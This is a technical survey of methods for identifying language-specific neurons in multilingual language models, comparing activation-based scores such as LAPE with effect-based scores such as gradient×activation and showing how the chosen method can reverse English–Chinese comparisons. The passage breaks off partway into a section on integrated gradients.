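# Finding language-specific neurons in multilingual models, and why comparisons between languages can change with the attribution method

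## Language-specific neurons and claims of asymmetry

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes several languages with one shared set of parameters, none assigned to a particular language in advance. Its training text is often split unevenly between languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, report that English made up 89.70% of the text on which Meta trained its LLaMA-2 models, and Chinese 0.13%. The models can still handle Chinese. Researchers who want to know how look for language-specific neurons, which are small computing units inside the network that matter more for one language than for others. They score every neuron, switch off the top-ranked ones and measure how much worse the model then predicts text in each language.

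This line of work took shape in 2024. Earlier studies had mostly examined models that encode text without generating it, and had searched for units that languages share. Tang and colleagues studied models that generate text, as did *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) and *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Researchers immediately began comparing languages, often English and Chinese. They claimed, for instance, that English has few neurons of its own, or that Chinese neurons are easier to isolate.

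### Neurons, loss and ablation

All these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward step then works on each token's vector by itself. For an input vector x its plain form is

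output = act(x W₁) W₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights and act is a fixed non-linear function. A *neuron* is one hidden unit in the middle of this formula. It multiplies x by its own column of W₁, sums the products and puts the sum through act. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that token. The activation then scales the neuron's own row of W₂, and the scaled row goes into the output. So a neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed direction to the outgoing one, strongly or weakly. Newer models such as LLaMA-2 also multiply the activation by a second weighted sum of x before applying W₂.

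Papers define "neuron" differently, so their percentages of "all neurons" are hard to compare. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 in the same 7-billion model. Zhao and colleagues call any row or column of a weight matrix a neuron, including those in attention.

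At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. Researchers average the loss over a text. If the average rises by one nat, the probability the model gives to the actual next token has fallen, on a geometric average, to about 37% of what it was. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss.

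*Ablation* means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or an average, and running the same text again. The damage is the resulting rise in loss, which cannot be determined from recorded activations alone. A neuron may fire on every Chinese sentence, yet removing it may barely affect the loss, because its row of W₂ barely changes the predictions or because other neurons do the same thing. A neuron that is equally active in all languages may also matter far more for one of them.

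### Three meanings of "language-specific"

In the weakest sense, a neuron is specific to Chinese if it fires mostly on Chinese text. Kojima and colleagues looked for neurons of this kind, ones that fire "uniquely for each language", and found that the sets for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%. When they held the German neurons at their typical values on German text, a small model, XGLM-564M, produced German in 95 of 100 free generations, up from none. This is good evidence that the neurons can push the model into German, but the experiment does not show whether the model needs them to process German.

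"Language-specific" can also mean that the model needs the neurons for a language, so removing them makes it worse at that language. Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.13% of neurons in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-2, and scored its summaries of news articles. The Chinese score fell from 61.1 to 0.00, while switching off equally many random neurons left it at 61.6. The French score fell from 14.2 to 0.83. Such results show that the model needs the neurons for Chinese or French, but a test on the targeted language alone would give the same result if the neurons were essential to every language.

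In the strictest sense of "language-specific", the model needs the neurons for that language and no other. Testing this requires checking other languages too, and studies usually find that the neurons matter more for one language but not only for it. In *CRANE*, a study of English, Chinese and Vietnamese, Le and Li (2026) argue that a neuron's activation does not imply that the model needs it, and they describe the neurons they found as "language-selective but non-exclusive".

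How many neurons a model appears to have for Chinese depends on the definition of "language-specific." *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, by how much their activations in one language or group of languages differ from those in the rest. Ablating the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01 nats. Ablating those assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24 nats, and the Japanese loss by 0.92. Counting only exclusive neurons would therefore suggest that Chinese has hardly any in this model, while counting all the neurons the model needs for Chinese would find plenty.

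### From texts to a damage table

Details vary a good deal, but most studies run through the same steps. Tang and colleagues' version is a convenient example.

1. **Texts.** They collected Wikipedia text in seven languages, 100 million tokens per language for finding neurons and a separate million for testing. (The Llama-3.1-8B study made do with 100,000 tokens per language for the first purpose.)
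2. **Score.** They gave each neuron a number called LAPE, which measures how unevenly its firing is spread over the languages. Other researchers estimate how much the neuron affects the model's output.
3. **Selection.** They kept the most uneven 1% and assigned a neuron to every language in which it fired often enough. One neuron can therefore belong to several languages.
4. **Ablation.** They set the neurons of one language to zero, then those of the next. As a control they did the same with random neurons.
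5. **Damage.** They measured the change in perplexity on the test text of every language.
6. **Comparison.** They laid the changes out in a grid, with a row for each ablated set and a column for each tested language. In LLaMA-2 7B the large values fell mainly on the diagonal, where the ablated language and the tested language are the same.

For two languages the grid shrinks to a two-by-two table. The figures below are invented, and each is a rise in loss in nats.

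| | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons ablated | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| English neurons ablated | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The *selectivity* of a set of neurons is the damage that ablating them does to their own language minus the damage to the other language. It is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the Chinese neurons and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the English neurons. The *interaction* is the sum of the two selectivities, here 1.8. It is positive when the ablations, taken together, damage the neurons' own language more than the other language. The *asymmetry* is the difference between the two selectivities, here 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 in favour of Chinese.

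A *double dissociation* is a result in which both selectivities are positive, as they are here. The term comes from the study of brain injuries, where one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse. This result rules out the explanation that ablating Chinese neurons hurts Chinese more than English only because Chinese prediction is more fragile under any ablation. If that were the reason, ablating English neurons would also hurt Chinese more, but the English row shows that it hurts English more.

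Now change one cell. Suppose that ablating the English neurons raises the English loss by 0.4 instead of 0.9. English selectivity drops to −0.2, and the double dissociation is gone. The interaction is still comfortably positive at 1.3, because the strong Chinese row carries the sum. And the asymmetry has *grown*, from 1.2 to 1.7, although nothing about the Chinese neurons has changed. A headline such as "Chinese is localised but English is not" may thus be mostly a fact about a failed search for English neurons. (With real data, "positive" should also mean positive beyond sampling error.)

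### Which asymmetry?

People who say that two languages are asymmetric can mean quite different things by it.

Some claims of asymmetry are about how many neurons each language has. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues assigned 836 neurons to English, 5,153 to Chinese and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other five languages. They guess that English, as the dominant language, needs fewer neurons of its own. Their layer-by-layer counts for other models give this some support. The counts add up to 95 English and 583 Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, but to 445 and 653 in BLOOM, whose training text was only about a third English. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and described the difference in counts as one between scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, while the overlaps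 they report imply only about 380 for Swedish and 390 for Danish.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that English has the "predominant number" of language-specific neurons in Vicuna and Mistral, both 7-billion-parameter models. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changes a layer's output. Vicuna is based on LLaMA-2 7B, where LAPE finds 95 English neurons, so the difference between models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But Zhao and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they infer the number from how little English neurons overlap with those of other languages. Kojima and colleagues could not have found a difference in number, because they took exactly 2,000 neurons for every language.

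Other claims of asymmetry concern selectivity, the quantity in the invented table. A language can have many neurons without having selective ones, so this claim is independent of the first. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), ablating a language's neurons always damaged that language most, but languages differed in how heavily they relied on their own neurons.

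The remaining claim concerns spillover, the damage that switching off one language's neurons does to another language. Selectivity can hide spillover, because damage of 2.0 to the neurons' own language and 0.5 to another gives the same difference as damage of 6.5 and 5.0. Spillover tends to occur between similar languages. Tang and colleagues saw it between Chinese and Japanese, whose neurons overlapped by about a quarter, and from French into Spanish. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that English and French ablations affected each other's language more than Chinese, and that Chinese ablations had weaker effects across languages. It measured how well the model predicts people's brain activity, so the result may not carry over to loss. English may also spill over regardless of similarity, if models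 process other languages partly in something close to English. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off neurons found with English prompts alone lowered accuracy in nearly all of the other languages tested. However, those neurons were selected for their link to types of fact, not to English.

Spillover from Chinese can also be large. When Zhao and colleagues ablated Chinese neurons in Vicuna's middle layers, accuracy on a reading test fell by 10.3 points in Chinese and by 12.5 in English. When they ablated Chinese neurons in the first eight layers instead, accuracy fell by a similar 10.8 points in Chinese but barely changed in English.

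These claims may not all hold under a different scoring method. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, the neurons that LAPE picked for Chinese raised the Chinese loss by 0.33 nats, while those it picked for English did no measurable damage to English. With the study's own score, the increases were 0.01 nats for Chinese and 1.47 for English. Part of this reversal may come from the size of the sets, because the two scores selected different numbers of neurons. These figures also cover only damage to the targeted language, not selectivity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem with selectivity itself. A clear advantage for Chinese did not hold when neurons were ranked by how strongly they fired instead of by their estimated effect on the loss (gradient×activation).

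## Ranking neurons by when they fire

Activation-based scores use only recorded activations and ignore how a neuron affects the rest of the network. Researchers run the model on text in several languages, record each neuron's activation at every token, and look for neurons whose activations differ between languages. Some scores use how often a neuron fires, while others use its average activation or the full distribution of its values. The choice of score can reverse a comparison between English and Chinese.

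### LAPE: how unevenly a neuron fires

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Many later studies use it or compare their own methods with it. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero. The procedure for each neuron is as follows.

1. For every language k, find the firing rate p_k, the share of tokens in that language at which the neuron fires.
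2. Divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages. The results q_k are shares that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k. It is low when one or two languages account for most of the firing.
4. Drop the neuron if its firing rate stays below a threshold in every language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which came to 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B.
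5. From the remaining neurons keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model, and assign each to every language in which its rate passes the threshold.

If a neuron fires on 60% of Chinese tokens and 5% of tokens in each of English, French and Spanish, its rates add up to 0.75. Chinese then has a share of 0.80 and each other language about 0.067, which gives an entropy of about 0.72 nats. A neuron with four equal rates has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the highest value possible with four languages. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in two languages and 5% in the other two has an entropy of about 0.96 nats.

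The activity filter in step 4 is necessary because step 2 discards how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 0.06, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.005 also give 0.72, although this neuron fires on only 6% of Chinese tokens.

The 1% in step 5 covers all the languages together, so a language's count depends on how extreme the other languages' neurons are as well as its own. Shared neurons also inflate the counts, because each is counted once for every language it is assigned to. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, which each counted for one and a half languages on average.

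Although LAPE can find neurons that fire for English, a less obvious bias in entropy makes it miss neurons that go quiet for English. Suppose a neuron fires on 5% of English tokens and on 60% of tokens in each of three other languages. It separates English from the rest just as sharply as the first neuron separated Chinese, yet its entropy is 1.19. Even if it never fired on English, its entropy would only drop to ln 3, or 1.10, which is still far too high for the lowest 1%. And if the neuron were selected, step 5 would assign it to the three other languages.

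### Average precision and differences in the mean

Kojima and colleagues use average precision to score how well each neuron detects a language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's activation over the tokens of each text and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. If the neuron detects French well, the French texts are at the top. To calculate the score for French, they find the share of texts that are French up to and including each French text in the ranking, then average those shares. If there were only two French texts and they came first and third, the average precision would be (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. With all 3,000 texts, a perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0.17 (the French share of the texts), and one with every French text at the bottom about 0.09.

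The researchers then keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. They adapted this method from Cuadros and colleagues, who had developed it for word-level concepts and used only the top neurons. The bottom neurons are those whose activation falls in the target language, so they include the kind that LAPE misses.

They turned out to matter a good deal when Kojima and colleagues steered free generation by holding a language's neurons at their typical values. In the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, 6% of the texts came out in Chinese without any intervention, 1% with the top neurons alone and 89% with the bottom neurons alone. In XGLM-564M the top neurons worked better than the bottom ones for every language except English, where the bottom neurons reached 77% and the top ones 62%. (In BLOOM the top neurons did slightly better for English, so this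 is a hint about English at most.)

Average precision depends only on how a neuron's activations order the texts. A neuron whose activation averages 0.02 on every French text and 0.01 on every other text gets a perfect score, even if that difference barely affects the model's output.

Neurons can also be ranked by the difference in mean activation, which is a neuron's average activation in the target language minus its average in the other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies, by Deng and colleagues and by Chou and colleagues, that ranked units this way and found the top-ranked units in each layer to be highly language-specific. This method has the opposite weakness, because the score grows with the scale of the activations. A unit whose average moves from 10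 to 11 outranks one that moves from 0 to 0.5, even if the first fluctuates by 5 within each language and the second by only 0.1. Tang and colleagues also tried putting average activations into the entropy formula in place of firing rates. The resulting sets were less language-specific than LAPE's. For example, ablating the Indonesian neurons also damaged the model's Spanish.

### LAPE on sparse-autoencoder features

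Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes labels such as "Chinese neuron" doubtful. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, Andrylie and colleagues used autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer, at most 32 of which are active at any token.

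The entropy formula also works for features, but the activity filter has to change. Features fire so rarely that the 95th percentile of their firing rates is 0.0007, compared with about one half for neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and a threshold that low excludes almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues therefore kept only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the sample texts in some language. They assigned each feature to every language in which its firing rate was at least half of its highest rate, and called it language-specific if only one language qualified. Of about two million features, 540 passed.

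Suppressing the features of one language mostly raised perplexity in that language, and it affected other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did. English was the exception. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features are finer-grained because English dominates the training text of both the model and the autoencoders, and that many of them therefore fire on fewer than 10% of tokens. If they are right, a filter meant to remove noise by dropping rarely firing features also removes some English features.

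A few of the 540 features also show that a feature's firing rate can suggest a different language from its firing strength. One "Japanese" feature responds strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" one responds to verb endings common in Romance languages.

### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* argues that a firing rate discards most of the information in a neuron's activations. In the Llama models, negative activations still affect the output because the activation function, SiLU, returns small negative numbers for negative inputs (down to about −0.28), and these scale the neuron's row of W₂. Only about a quarter of all activations in Llama-3.1-8B are positive.

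The method draws a histogram of the neuron's activations for each language and measures how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then splits the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. The cut-off comes from the lowest 1% of overlaps and was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

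Suppose a neuron's overlap is 0.30 between English and Chinese, 0.35 between English and French, and 0.80 between Chinese and French. English's largest overlap with another language is 0.35, while the largest for both Chinese and French is 0.80. The method therefore separates English from the other two. Because 0.35 is below the cut-off, it labels the neuron as an English neuron, whether the English activations are higher or lower than the others.

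The researchers tested the method on seven languages. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, instead of with zero. On Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, the 2,972 single-language neurons did an average of 1.20 nats of damage to their own language, compared with 0.57 for LAPE's 4,587 neurons. Damage per neuron was 4.9 times as high as LAPE's, and 5.4 times as high on a second test set. This measure favors methods that select small sets, but when the researchers compared sets of equal size, the ratio of damage in the targeted languages to damage in other languages was still four to eight times higher than LAPE's in this model.

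The method selects the neurons whose averages differ most between languages and then moves them by exactly that difference, which might explain its better results. In a control experiment, moving random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations caused 0.013 nats of damage.

The size of the gain depends on the type of ablation. When the researchers set the neurons to zero, average damage was 0.37 nats for the new method and 0.41 for LAPE, and the advantage per neuron shrank from 4.9 to about 2.4. The result for English changed most. Ablating its 188 neurons did 1.47 nats of damage to English under the first intervention, but setting them to zero did only 0.01.

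The reason is the one the entropy example suggested. About 70% of these English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, and most are clearly positive on other languages. Setting them to zero barely changes their activations on English text, whereas setting them to their average in other languages makes them fire as they would on text in those languages. The 1.47 nats therefore show that English prediction gets worse when these neurons become active. They are weak evidence that English prediction depends on anything the neurons contribute, which is what people usually take "English neurons" to mean.

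In a steering experiment on the same model, researchers separated the English neurons by the sign of their average activation on English text. They set the current language's neurons to their average activation in other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average activation in that language. They then checked which language the model produced.

| English neurons used | From English into another language | From another language into English |
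|---|---|---|
| Positive average (68 neurons) | 15% | 96% |
| Negative average | 75% | 71% |
| Negative average, best 68 | 76% | 43% |
| LAPE's English neurons (61) | 1% | 97% |

The positive neurons are good for switching the model into English and the negative ones for switching it out of English, though using the negative neurons also produced English fairly often. LAPE's English neurons behave just like the positive group, so anyone who had only LAPE would conclude that English neurons do nothing to keep the model in English.

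Much of the method's design seems not to matter. Using anywhere from 50 to 800 histogram bins selects nearly the same neurons, and so does using other measures of overlap. Measures that account for the distance between activation values behave differently. One of them, the Wasserstein distance, selected almost twice as many neurons, and intervening on its top 2,972 did about half the damage, because it ranks neurons with the largest fluctuations first. A difference in means also depends on scale, so it may well have the same problem.

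LAPE is more sensitive than the researchers' own method to where in the network the activation is read. In gated models such as Llama-3.1, it is normally read before the multiplication by the second weighted sum. After that multiplication, the value is positive about half the time in every layer, so firing rates hardly differ between languages. When the researchers selected neurons by the multiplied value but intervened in the same place as before, LAPE's ratio of damage in the targeted language to damage in other languages fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while the ratio for their method fell from 274 to 194.

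### How the rule shapes the neuron counts

The same study allows a direct comparison of the number of English and Chinese neurons. It gives two versions of its distribution-aware counts: one includes only neurons specific to a single language, and the other also includes neurons that the language shares with one or two others.

| Model | LAPE (English / Chinese) | Distribution-aware, one language only | Distribution-aware, shared neurons included |
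|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 / 715 | 188 / 27 | 264 / 403 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 / 657 | 152 / 44 | 227 / 369 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90 / 530 | 120 / 113 | 334 / 680 |

LAPE identifies 6 to 15 times as many neurons for Chinese as for English. English has more when only exclusive neurons are counted, with seven times as many as Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B. When shared neurons are included, Chinese again has more, but at most twice as many. All of these counts use activation-based scores and compare the same languages in the same models.

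Results for Chinese and English weaken Tang and colleagues' guess that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The distribution-aware study describes Qwen3-4B as heavily specialised in Chinese, so if the guess were right, Chinese should have comparatively few neurons in that model. But LAPE assigns Chinese about 15% of all selected neurons in Qwen3-4B and 16% in Llama-3.1-8B. LAPE does select few English neurons in all three models, but it counts only positive activations. In each model, most of the English neurons that the distribution-aware method finds have negative average activations on English text, so LAPE's rule seems to cause at least part of the English shortage.

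*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) tested ParsBERT, a text-encoding model trained only on Persian, on translations of the same 1,000 sentences in eight languages. It applied LAPE to the elements of the model's hidden vectors rather than to feed-forward neurons. LAPE assigned by far the most elements to Japanese, a few to Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and none to English, French, German or Turkish.

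Basirat and colleagues explain the Persian model's count for Japanese by pointing to the script and to a Persian tokenizer that has few pieces in common with Japanese text. The count doesn't show that the model has special machinery for Japanese. They also found that the language of English tokens could be recovered moderately well from the full vectors, even though English had a count of zero. They warn that a small count does not mean the information is missing, since it may be spread over units that several languages share. The four languages without any units are also the four that use the Latin alphabet. A unit that fires equally on those four languages and on no others has an entropy of ln 4, so it ranks well behind a unit that fires only on Japanese, which has an entropy of zero.

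Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LAPE scores are relative to the languages present, so a neuron's score can change when the researcher adds or removes a language, even if the model stays the same. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the large number of Tibetan neurons to script, but some of the surplus may reflect a lack of close relatives in the sample. Their 21 languages include at least six Germanic ones, while Tibetan's only relative in the set is Chinese. A neuron that fires equally for six Germanic languages and no others has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, while one that fires only for Tibetan has an entropy of zero. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total.

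The distribution-aware method's results also depend on which languages are included. In Llama-3.1-8B, it assigned 27 neurons to Chinese alone and 232 to Chinese and Japanese together. If the researchers had left Japanese out and kept the same cut-off, most of those 232 would presumably have been assigned to Chinese alone. Chinese would then have had around 260 neurons, more than the 188 for English, and the order of the two languages would have reversed again.

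Selecting a fixed number of neurons per language, such as Kojima and colleagues' 2,000, avoids these problems by making the counts equal, but the quality of the selected neurons can still differ between languages. The 2,000th Chinese neuron may be an excellent detector while the 2,000th English neuron is a poor one, so readers need to see the scores at the cut-off as well as the number selected.

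### What the firing record leaves out

These scores are attractive because they take little compute. They require no gradients, and one run over the texts is enough to score every neuron for every language. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so ablating each one to measure its effect would take about 459,000 more runs. In the distribution-aware study, once the histograms had been built, comparing them for all neurons took about ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

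The neurons found this way often affect the model's output in their language. When Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Raising the Indonesian neurons' activations to their usual level increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

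But none of the formulas use the neuron's row of W₂, so setting that row to zero would not change the neuron's score. LAPE's 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B barely affected the English loss, and replacing their activations lowered accuracy on an English reading test by only a third of a percentage point, compared with 6.6 points for the distribution-aware English neurons.

In this model, the other method selected only 989 of the 4,587 neurons that LAPE selected. Ablating the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected raised the loss on their own language by an average of 0.10 nats, about a third of the increase from ablating the 1,983 that only the other method selected. Most neurons on the LAPE list fire unevenly across languages, but as a group they have little influence on the loss.

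The opposite error is harder to detect. Neither method will select a neuron that has the same activations in every language, even if later layers use its output only for Chinese. Finding such a neuron requires a score that includes what happens after it fires. Le and Li's *CRANE* compares LAPE with such a score.

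## Ranking neurons by their effect on the model

The most direct way to learn what a neuron does for Chinese is to switch it off and measure the model's loss on Chinese text. This takes a separate run for each neuron, so researchers instead rank neurons by effect-based scores, which approximate the result for all neurons at once. Unlike a firing rate, which is measured directly, most of these scores estimate how much switching off a neuron would harm the model, so they can be wrong.

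### Measuring the change in a layer's output

PLND, short for parallel language-specific neuron detection, is the method Zhao and colleagues used on Vicuna and Mistral. It starts from an actual removal. If h is the vector entering a layer and T is what the layer does to it, the importance of neuron N for a document c is

Imp(N | c) = ‖T₋N(h) − T(h)‖

where T₋N is the layer without the neuron and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in that language's corpus.

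For feed-forward neurons, one pass over the text is enough to score them all. The layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, the activation a times the neuron's row w of W₂. Removing a neuron removes its term, so its importance at a single token is |a| × ‖w‖. In gated models, a is the value after the gating multiplication.

PLND fixes one fault of the activation-based scores by giving a score of zero to any neuron whose row of W₂ is zero. But the length of the row is the same in every language, so it cancels when a researcher compares one neuron's importance in Chinese and in English, leaving only the ratio of the two activations. PLND is therefore much closer to an activation-based score for comparing languages than it appears from its definition.

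Under the threshold rule, adding documents can shrink a language's set of neurons but never enlarge it, and one unusual document is enough to exclude a neuron. The rule doesn't compare languages, so a neuron with a large output on all text qualifies for every language. But Zhao and colleagues argue from additional experiments that the neurons English shares with other languages are not general-purpose. Ablation confirms that both Vicuna and Mistral depend on the selected neurons.

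A more basic problem is that the length of a change in a layer's output does not determine how much the model's output changes. The effect also depends on the direction of the change, because a small change in one direction may strongly affect later layers while a large change in another may have little or no effect.

### Gradient×activation

To include the rest of the network, treat the loss as a function L(a) of one neuron's activation, with everything after it recomputed as usual. The damage from setting the neuron to zero is L(0) − L(a). Finding L(0) would take a separate run, but the derivative g = ∂L/∂a, the slope of the loss at the current activation, comes cheaply. Following the tangent line from a down to 0 gives

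L(0) ≈ L(a) + (0 − a) × g

and therefore

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a × g.

Gradient×activation multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is −0.3, a higher activation lowers the loss, and the product is −0.6. Zeroing the neuron would therefore raise the loss by an estimated 0.6 nats. A neuron has one activation per token, so the products are summed over all the tokens in a text. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the slopes for all neurons in one backward pass. Wu and colleagues rank neurons by this product when they compare Chinese with English.

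The slope itself has two parts. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output vector, then g is the dot product of w and δ, and

|a × g| = |a| × ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w and δ. The first two factors are the PLND score. The other two add how sensitive the loss is to this layer's output and whether the neuron pushes in a direction that matters. Both can differ between Chinese and English text even if the activation does not.

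Gradient×activation also avoids a problem that LAPE has in gated models, where the result depends on whether the activation is read before or after it is multiplied by the other factor in the gate, u. The activation before the multiplication is 1/u times the activation after it, and its gradient is u times the gradient after it, so their product is the same in both places.

Using the gradient adds a problem when the model predicts one language better than another. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit (the model's raw output for that token, before conversion to a probability) is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. It is −0.1 when p is 0.9 and −0.9 when p is 0.1. Gradients throughout the network therefore tend to be larger in magnitude for the language the model predicts worse, and subtracting one language's scores from the other's will tend to favor that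 language. Dividing each neuron's score by the total over all neurons for the same language would remove the overall difference in scale.

### Positive and negative effects

The estimate, −a × g, is negative for some neurons, meaning that the loss should fall if they are removed. Many studies take the absolute value, which ranks these neurons alongside those whose removal should raise the loss.

Suppose removing one neuron would raise the Chinese loss by 0.05 nats and removing another would lower it by 0.05. Both get an absolute score of 0.05, so a set of "Chinese neurons" chosen by absolute score may include some that make Chinese prediction worse. Ablating the two together may leave the loss unchanged, and a reader could wrongly conclude that Chinese prediction depends on neither.

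Such neurons are easy to find. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. Nearly a fifth of the groups they classified mainly suppress particular tokens. One pair of neurons suppresses the word "fractions". On a prompt where that word was already the model's top prediction, removing the pair raised the word's probability from 21% to 74%. If "fractions" was the right word, the model predicted better without these neurons.

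Shilov and colleagues used the absolute value because they wanted to find any neuron that influences a prediction. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues kept the sign in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) because they were looking for neurons that help a model choose the right verb form, as in "The key to the cabinet is". A study that measures success by how much its ablations damage the model has the same reason to keep the sign.

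A neuron's score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging over tokens. If removing a neuron would raise the loss by 0.3 nats on half of the tokens and lower it by 0.3 nats on the rest, averaging first gives a score of zero, while taking absolute values first gives 0.3. Two studies that both report "mean absolute gradient×activation" can therefore rank this neuron at opposite ends.

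### Two neurons that change places

An invented example shows how far a neuron's activation and its effect on the model can diverge. Raising either neuron's activation lowers the loss, and the table gives the size of each gradient.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, Chinese / English | 10 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Gradient, Chinese / English | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.05 |
| Gradient×activation, Chinese / English | 0.10 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
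| Difference in activation | 9 | 0 |
| Difference in gradient×activation | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Neuron A responds strongly to Chinese text, but the loss hardly depends on it. Neuron B is equally active in both languages, perhaps because it tracks something general, and later neurons that are active only on Chinese text might use its output. Ranking by activation difference therefore puts A first and gives B a score of zero, while gradient×activation scores B ten times higher than A. PLND would miss B because B's score is the same in both languages. LAPE might miss both neurons, since it uses how often a neuron fires, which can't be determined from average activation.

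The last row depends on subtraction. Dividing the Chinese score by the English one instead would make A and B tie, each with a ratio of 10. The description "ranked by gradient×activation" is therefore incomplete without the method used to compare the two languages.

### Corrections to the plain gradient

Gradient×activation assumes that zero is the right baseline, that the loss changes linearly between zero and the current activation, and that the ordinary gradient divides credit fairly among neurons. Researchers have proposed corrections for each assumption.

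**Attribution patching** replaces zero with the neuron's activation on a second text, a*, so the estimated change in loss becomes (a* − a) × g. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) derives this estimate as a first-order approximation to activation patching, in which researchers copy a* into the original run and measure the effect. Activation patching needs a run for every combination of text and component, while the approximation covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass per text.

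The second text usually differs from the first in only one respect. For example, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas et al., 2026) pairs sums such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 to find the neurons that matter for addition. Texts in different languages can't be paired this way, because a Chinese sentence and its English translation don't line up token by token. A natural substitute for a* is the neuron's average activation in other languages.

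The choice of comparison value could determine whether English appears to have any language-specific neurons. Most of the English neurons found by the distribution-aware method barely activate on English text, so comparing their activations with zero would give them tiny scores whatever their gradients. Comparing them with their average activations on other languages could give them large scores.

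For English verb agreement, the comparison value barely affected the ranking. Yao and colleagues scored the neurons of Pythia-1b, a small language model, twice, once using zero as the comparison value and once using the neuron's activation on the sentence with the opposite subject number. Both rankings had the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and they shared 944 of their top 1,024.

**Integrated gradients** deals with saturation, where the loss is flat at the current activation but steep on the way to zero. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the correct one's logit is higher by 2a, where a is the neuron's activation. At a = 3, the correct token has probability 0.998 and the slope of the loss is about −0.005, so gradient×activation predicts that zeroing the neuron will raise the loss by 0.015 nats. The loss actually rises by 0.69 nats, because the two tokens become equally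 likely.

Integrated gradients takes the slope at several points along the path and averages them:

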